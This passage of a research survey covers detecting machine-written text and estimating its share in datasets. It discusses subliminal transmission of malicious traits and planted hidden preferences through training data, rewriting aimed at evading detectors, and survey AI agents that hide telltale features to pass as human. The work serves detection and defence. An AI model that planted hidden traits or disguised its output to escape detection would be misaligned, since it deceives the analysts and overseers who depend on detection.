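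The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers took number lists from a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models trained on lists from harmless models. The researchers could not reliably detect the traits by reading through data of this kind or by having language models classify it.

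The trait must still affect the distribution of the numbers. If the owl-loving model produced exactly the same distribution as an ordinary copy, the two models' lists would train students in the same way. A two-sample test with enough lists from both copies should therefore find a difference. But the test requires an unaltered copy of the right model, and it would show only that the two sets of numbers differ, without identifying a preference for owls or malicious intent.

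Cloud and colleagues found that transmission usually fails when the two models have different origins. For example, training on lists from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preferences to models from another family. They also proved that if two models start from the same parameters and one is then altered, a small training step on any of the altered model's outputs moves the other model toward it, or at least not away from it.

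Later work helps explain how this transmission happens. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model's internal representation links certain numbers to certain words, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that transmission doesn't depend on such links. They traced it to a few "divergence tokens", the numbers in a list where models with different preferences would have chosen differently. Hiding these tokens during training mostly stopped the transmission, as did small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts. The effect of such small changes makes accidental transmission through ordinary web text seem less likely.

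The restriction to related models may not hold for deliberately selected data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to choose a subset of an ordinary dataset so that a model trained on the subset acquires a hidden preference or replies in a language the subset doesn't contain. The effect carried over to models with different architectures. Every item in such a subset is genuine, so checking where each one came from would not help, but comparing the subset with the full dataset might.

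### Traces in the finished model

Tom Sander and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the watermark. Someone with the key can then test for it in the model's word choices. When the model's parameters were public, this test detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

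Suppose a watermarking key marks half of the possible next words as favored at every step. A model that never saw watermarked text picks a favored word 50% of the time. If training has raised this to 50.5%, the excess is undetectable in any single sentence, but a test on about 180,000 words of the model's output would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. A positive result shows that watermarked text was in the training data but doesn't identify the documents, and the test can't detect unwatermarked text.

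Without a watermark, style can leave a fainter trace of the training data. Desai and colleagues asked leading models to name the company behind 34 models' writing. Three of them attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. One of the three, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by an earlier Kimi model to Moonshot. The result is consistent with Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, but style attribution alone can't prove it, because a detector may attribute an unfamiliar model's text to a familiar one. To check this, the researchers looked for Claude's particular habits and found its dry wit far more often in Kimi K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models.

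## What paraphrasing and obfuscation do to aggregate estimates

Most of the methods so far depend on a reference for machine text, such as reviews that GPT-4 wrote or a detector's sensitivity on test essays. But people often change machine text before anyone measures it. They edit it by hand, ask another model to paraphrase it, or run it through an obfuscation tool, which rewrites it so that detectors are less likely to flag it. These changes can make the estimate of the machine share wrong long before the machine items become undetectable in the dataset, so the analyst has to consider the two problems separately.

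### The share goes wrong before the signal disappears

The word that appears in 5% of human documents and 7% of machine documents might appear in only 5.5% of machine documents after rewriting. The gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.5, so by the inverse-square rule the analyst would need roughly 16 times as much data. By the exact formula, telling an all-machine set from an all-human one would take about 17,000 documents instead of 1,200, and a large review site has that many.

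An analyst who doesn't know about the rewriting still divides by the old gap of 2 points. If 40% of the documents are machine-made, the word appears in 5.2% of them, and the estimate is (0.052 − 0.05)/0.02 = 10%, a quarter of the true share. Collecting more documents only narrows the margin of error around 10%. In general,

reported share = α × (q′ − p)/(q − p)

where p is the human rate, q is the machine rate the analyst assumes, and q′ is the machine rate after rewriting.

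The same formula applies to corrected detector counts. If a detector's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% unnoticed while its false-positive rate stays at 2%, the reported share is (0.50 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 62% of the true one. A true 10% is reported as 6.2%, and a true 50% as 31%. The error in percentage points therefore grows with the true share of machine text.

A constant loss of sensitivity at least preserves relative trends, because a doubling of the true share still appears as a doubling. But if rewriting becomes more common during the period, the estimates understate the growth. For example, if the true share rises from 10% to 20% while sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, the reported share rises only from 10% to 12.3%.

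### Rewriting one side or both

How much rewriting can hide depends on whose text it changes. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that applying the same operation to two distributions can't move them further apart. If K is the rewriting, P the human distribution and Q the machine one, then

δ(K(P), K(Q)) ≤ δ(P, Q)

where δ is the total variation distance. The reason is simple. If rewriting every text made the two sources easier to tell apart, a detector could rewrite each text itself before judging it. But δ already describes the best that any detector can do with the original texts.

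The inequality applies when, for example, everyone uses the same grammar checker. It doesn't apply when a tool obfuscates only machine text, because P doesn't change. The distance can then rise or fall by up to δ(Q, K(Q)), which is how far the tool moves the machine text. Suppose a tool removes the word in the example. If it processes all documents, the word appears in none of them and the gap vanishes. If it processes only the machine documents, the word appears in 5% of human documents and no machine documents, a wider gap than before. An analyst looking for an unusual shortage of the word would find the machine text more easily, but one using the old formula would get an impossible estimate of −25% for a set that is 10% machine-written.

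In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), an open language model rewrote machine texts three times to make them sound more human, but a detector built on RoBERTa, an older neural network, still caught 95% of them. The rewriting raised the texts' verb variety from 0.766 to 0.924, further from the human value of 0.572.

### Edited and expanded peer reviews

Much rewriting is ordinary editing by people who aren't trying to hide anything. Liang and colleagues tested how such editing affects their word-frequency estimates for peer reviews. When ChatGPT proofread human reviews for typos and grammar, the estimated machine-generated share rose from 1.5% to 2.2% for ICLR, from 0.9% to 1.5% for NeurIPS and from 2.3% to 3.0% for CoRL. These changes are within the margins of error. Even if every reviewer had used ChatGPT as a proofreader, that would explain less than one percentage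 point of the 10.6% estimated for ICLR 2024.

They also tested reviews that GPT-4 had expanded from a short outline of a human review, reviews written from a different prompt, and GPT-4 reviews measured against a reference corpus from the older GPT-3.5. The table gives the estimates when the true machine share was 25%:

| Machine text in the test set | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 | CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
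| Same prompt as the reference corpus | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| Different prompt | 22.2% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| Expanded from an outline | 22.7% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4 text, GPT-3.5 reference corpus | 28.9% | 29.4% | 26.4% |

Subtracting the small positive estimate for purely human reviews leaves the expanded reviews with 84% to 97% as much signal as reviews written with the reference prompt, so the method mostly counts an expanded outline as machine writing. The estimate in the last row is too high, presumably because GPT-4 uses the telltale adjectives more than GPT-3.5 does. An outdated reference corpus can therefore make an estimate too high as well as too low.

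Nobody wrote these reviews to evade detection, though, and the tests say nothing about how the method copes with text that someone has disguised.

### Detectors against obfuscated text

Item-level detectors have been tested on disguised text more often than aggregate estimators have. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages in six genres, from novels to résumés, and had four language models write matching ones. For every combination of genre and model, Pangram missed at most 2% of the machine passages, OriginalityAI at most 4.5% and GPTZero at most 7%. These figures somewhat understate the miss rates because the researchers tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages. When a commercial obfuscation tool rewrote the machine text, Pangram's miss rate stayed low, but the other two detectors were susceptible.

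*Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest where some teams built detectors and others tried to evade them. The best of 24 detectors had a mean score of 0.99 out of 1 on a test that included obfuscated text, compared with 0.92 for the best of the organizers' own baselines. But on average, the detectors mistook texts in the hardest evasive set for human writing about 63% of the time. That average includes weak entries, and each set had only 22 texts. In a separate task, 21 detectors tried to sort texts into six kinds of human and machine collaboration, such as machine-polished human writing and disguised machine writing. The best had an F1 score of only 0.65, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. Adding up such labels would give a poor estimate of each kind's share of a dataset.

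Aggregate estimates are less accurate when the rewriting targets a particular detector. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write scientific abstracts. Pangram detected 96% of them. After the abstracts were rewritten to evade Pangram, it detected only 27%, though they generally kept their content, according to a check by another model. Pangram had almost no false positives in this test, so if everyone rewrote machine text this way, an estimate that assumed 96% detection would be 28% of the true share, and a true 10% would come out as 2.8%. If one in five machine texts were rewritten this way, the estimate would be 8.6%. The error in an aggregate estimate therefore depends as much on how many people use obfuscation as on how well it works.

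Older and freely available detectors lose accuracy more easily. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa detector whose AUROC fell from 0.98 on familiar kinds of text to 0.78 after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the test texts. *ARB* (2026) cites a result in which similar detectors lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy when ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarized or paraphrased. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a study of American federal agency texts, four of five detectors did not exceed an AUROC of 0.8 on rewrites by current models, even before any obfuscation. None of the five was a leading commercial detector.

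Shen and colleagues also found that their detector confidently labeled most human texts as machine-written when the topics were missing from its training data, which raises the count. If a dataset contains both disguised machine text and human text on unfamiliar topics, the two errors partly cancel, and a raw count could look plausible by luck.

### New models look like obfuscation

A newly released model can unintentionally have the same effect as an obfuscation tool. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it write 100 abstracts, and the detector Pangram labeled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, and after an update in May it did much better on GPT-5.4 too. Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time, and Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ. Their abstracts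 may have been unlike the text that Pangram tested.

That gap could appear as a false trend in a tracking study. If many authors had switched to GPT-5.4 in March, the estimated share would have fallen that month and jumped in May, even though the amount of AI use had not changed. As with an updated reference corpus, the analyst has to rescore the old texts with the new version before comparing them with newer ones.

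### Few direct tests on whole datasets

Researchers have published few direct tests of population estimates on obfuscated data. The closest is another experiment by Ren and colleagues, who alternated between rewriting machine text to evade a detector and retraining the detector on the results. Each new version took more attempts to evade, but the rewriting kept succeeding. In the third round, the detector caught 49% of the machine sentences. Its accuracy implies a false-positive rate of about 11%, so it would have flagged about 30% of a set that was half machine-written. Ren and colleagues confirm that prevalence estimates from such detectors became much more biased on the rewritten text. They did not test the word-frequency method in this experiment.

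They then tried learning from the dataset itself. The analyst needs texts known to be human and the unlabeled set, and trains a classifier to

label as little of the set as possible human, while labeling every known human text human

Human texts in the set resemble the known ones, so the classifier can't relabel them without breaking the rule. It can relabel everything else, including kinds of rewritten text that nobody has labeled before. In the third round, this method caught 99% of the machine sentences with a false-positive rate of about 10%, so it would have flagged about 55% of a set that was half machine-generated. The method works because many people use the same few models and tools, so the disguised items resemble one another even when each one passes as human on its own.

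A classifier trained on both human and rewritten sentences could still separate them almost perfectly. The obfuscation had helped the text evade Pangram without making it match the distribution of human writing.

In the main experiment, 75% of the unlabeled sentences were machine-written, far more than in a typical survey or journal, although the researchers report that the method also worked with fairly small amounts. The method assumes that the human texts in the set follow the same distribution as the known human texts. If human writing has drifted, the classifier will label the changed writing as machine text.

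### Survey agents in disguise

Surveys offer one of the few tests that change the type of disguise step by step. Wang and colleagues measured how well SPABD, their detector for whole sets of open-ended answers, recognized AI agents that imitated real respondents. All the agents had already disguised their wording. Some also hid their habit of answering too many questions, some hid their unusual answer lengths, and some hid both. The table shows the AUROC:

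| Survey | No further disguise | Number of answers hidden | Answer length hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Researchers' social media use | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Mental health in technology | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Average, SPABD | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Average, best existing detector | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Hiding one feature lowers SPABD's score by only about 0.05 on average, because SPABD uses the most suspicious of four features and the other three remain. Hiding two lowers it by 0.16. On the social media survey, the shortest, the result of 0.56 is hardly distinguishable from guessing, since it has a standard deviation of 0.10 across random choices of reference respondents.

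The correction formula also fails for that survey. Across the four settings, a threshold that flagged 1% of people caught 0.8% of the agents. The formula divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is slightly negative here, so its estimate is meaningless at any sample size.

Using the most suspicious feature helps mainly when agents try to evade detection. Averaging the features worked a little better when agents made no effort to look human (AUROC 0.776 against 0.751), but when they varied the length of their answers to do so, the average fell to 0.722 while the maximum scored 0.839. Replacing one of the five genuine reference respondents with an agent also lowered SPABD's mean AUROC from 0.751 to 0.730, and replacing two lowered it to 0.692.

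### Signals in the ideas

Rewriting usually changes wording more than content, so a detector that relies on content should be harder to evade. IdeaLens, which Rajendhran and colleagues released in October 2026, classifies a document from an outline instead of its text. For comparison, they trained the same network on the same documents with the wording left in. When obfuscation tools and other attacks altered machine text, IdeaLens's detection rate fell by 6.4 points on average and the comparison model's fell by 10.6. The rate for Pangram 4, which uses the wording, fell by 4.9. Relying on content therefore gives some protection, but a well-trained detector that uses wording can be just as robust. IdeaLens was weaker against one paraphrasing tool, detecting 77.6% of its output while Pangram 4 detected 95.1%. The researchers suspect that this tool changes the content as well.

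Reducing a document to an outline can help a real detector, because it stops the detector from relying on features that rewriting easily changes. An ideal detector would gain nothing, since by the data-processing inequality an outline can't contain more evidence about the document's origin than the document does. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) scores each original text along with one version that preserves its ideas and another that preserves its style. On text altered by humans or obfuscation tools, this improved AUROC by 22.3% over a strong baseline.

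Using a content signal also changes what the prevalence α measures. When models wrote documents from detailed human outlines, IdeaLens flagged 7% and Pangram 4 flagged 92%. When people wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% and Pangram 4 flagged 8%. If many people have models write up their own ideas, a dataset could have a high machine share according to Pangram 4 and a low one according to IdeaLens, even without obfuscation.

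### What protects an estimate

The most direct protection is a current reference corpus that includes rewritten machine text. It works best with several signals that respond differently to rewriting. Suppose a dataset is 70% human text, 10% plain machine text and 20% rewritten machine text, and the analyst counts two words:

| | Human text | Plain machine text | Rewritten machine text | Whole dataset |
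|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 5% | 7% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Word B | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2.5% |

An analyst who ignores rewriting gets a machine share of 15% from word A and 50% from word B. This disagreement signals that the reference corpus is wrong. With the rewritten column, the two words give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them recovers the 10% and the 20%. If rewriting affected both words in the same proportion, the two estimates would match but still be wrong.

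The human reference text also has to be current. When Ren and colleagues gave the word-frequency method a reference corpus from 2010, it attributed 2.3% of the sentences in that year's abstracts to machines, but 15.1% of those in abstracts from 2020, when practically none were machine-generated. Most studies have a much shorter gap than ten years, but recent writing that is certainly human gets harder to find every year.

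An analyst without samples of rewritten text can still report a lower bound. Holzwarth and colleagues' bound for marker words, (f − p)/(1 − p), also works for detector counts if f is the flagged share and p is the false-positive rate. In the essay example, where sensitivity drops to 50%, the detector flags 6.8% of essays and the bound is 4.9%. This is well below the true 10%, but the bound holds however well people disguise their text, as long as the false-positive rate is right.

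Having many texts from each source also helps. Suppose a detector catches 27% of rewritten machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts. If an analyst checks 20 texts per source and suspects any source with three or more flags, they would catch 94% of the machine sources and wrongly suspect about one human source in 1,000. The real error rates would be higher, because texts from the same person are not independent.

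Finally, aggregate detection is easier when people disguise their texts without coordinating. Ren and colleagues mention a case reported in The New York Times, in which two professors asked students to admit to forbidden use of language models. A single reply containing the phrase "sincerely apologize" would have looked normal, but an unusually large share of the replies contained it, which suggests that many students had used a model to write the apology.

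### An adversary who matches everything

A single well-informed adversary could remove such patterns by planning the whole set. To hide completely, the adversary has to match the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of features occurs. Twenty yes-or-no features form 190 pairs and about a million full combinations. The items must also differ from one another as human items do, and the set must have the right mix of authors and topics.

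If the adversary succeeds, δ is 0 for single items and for sets of any size. Every feature then has the same expected frequency whether α is 0% or 50%, so no estimator can tell the two apart, however much data it has. If the adversary only comes close, the machine items remain detectable in principle, but the analyst may need an unrealistic number of them and a nearly perfect human reference.

Imitating the statistics of human data is hard for prose, but it may already be feasible for short numerical records, as with the Gaussian copula in the Lithuanian survey study. Because such an imitation has to be fitted to real answers, researchers should be careful about publishing the human data they use as a reference. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the answers, such as the chat histories that Prolific workers donated.
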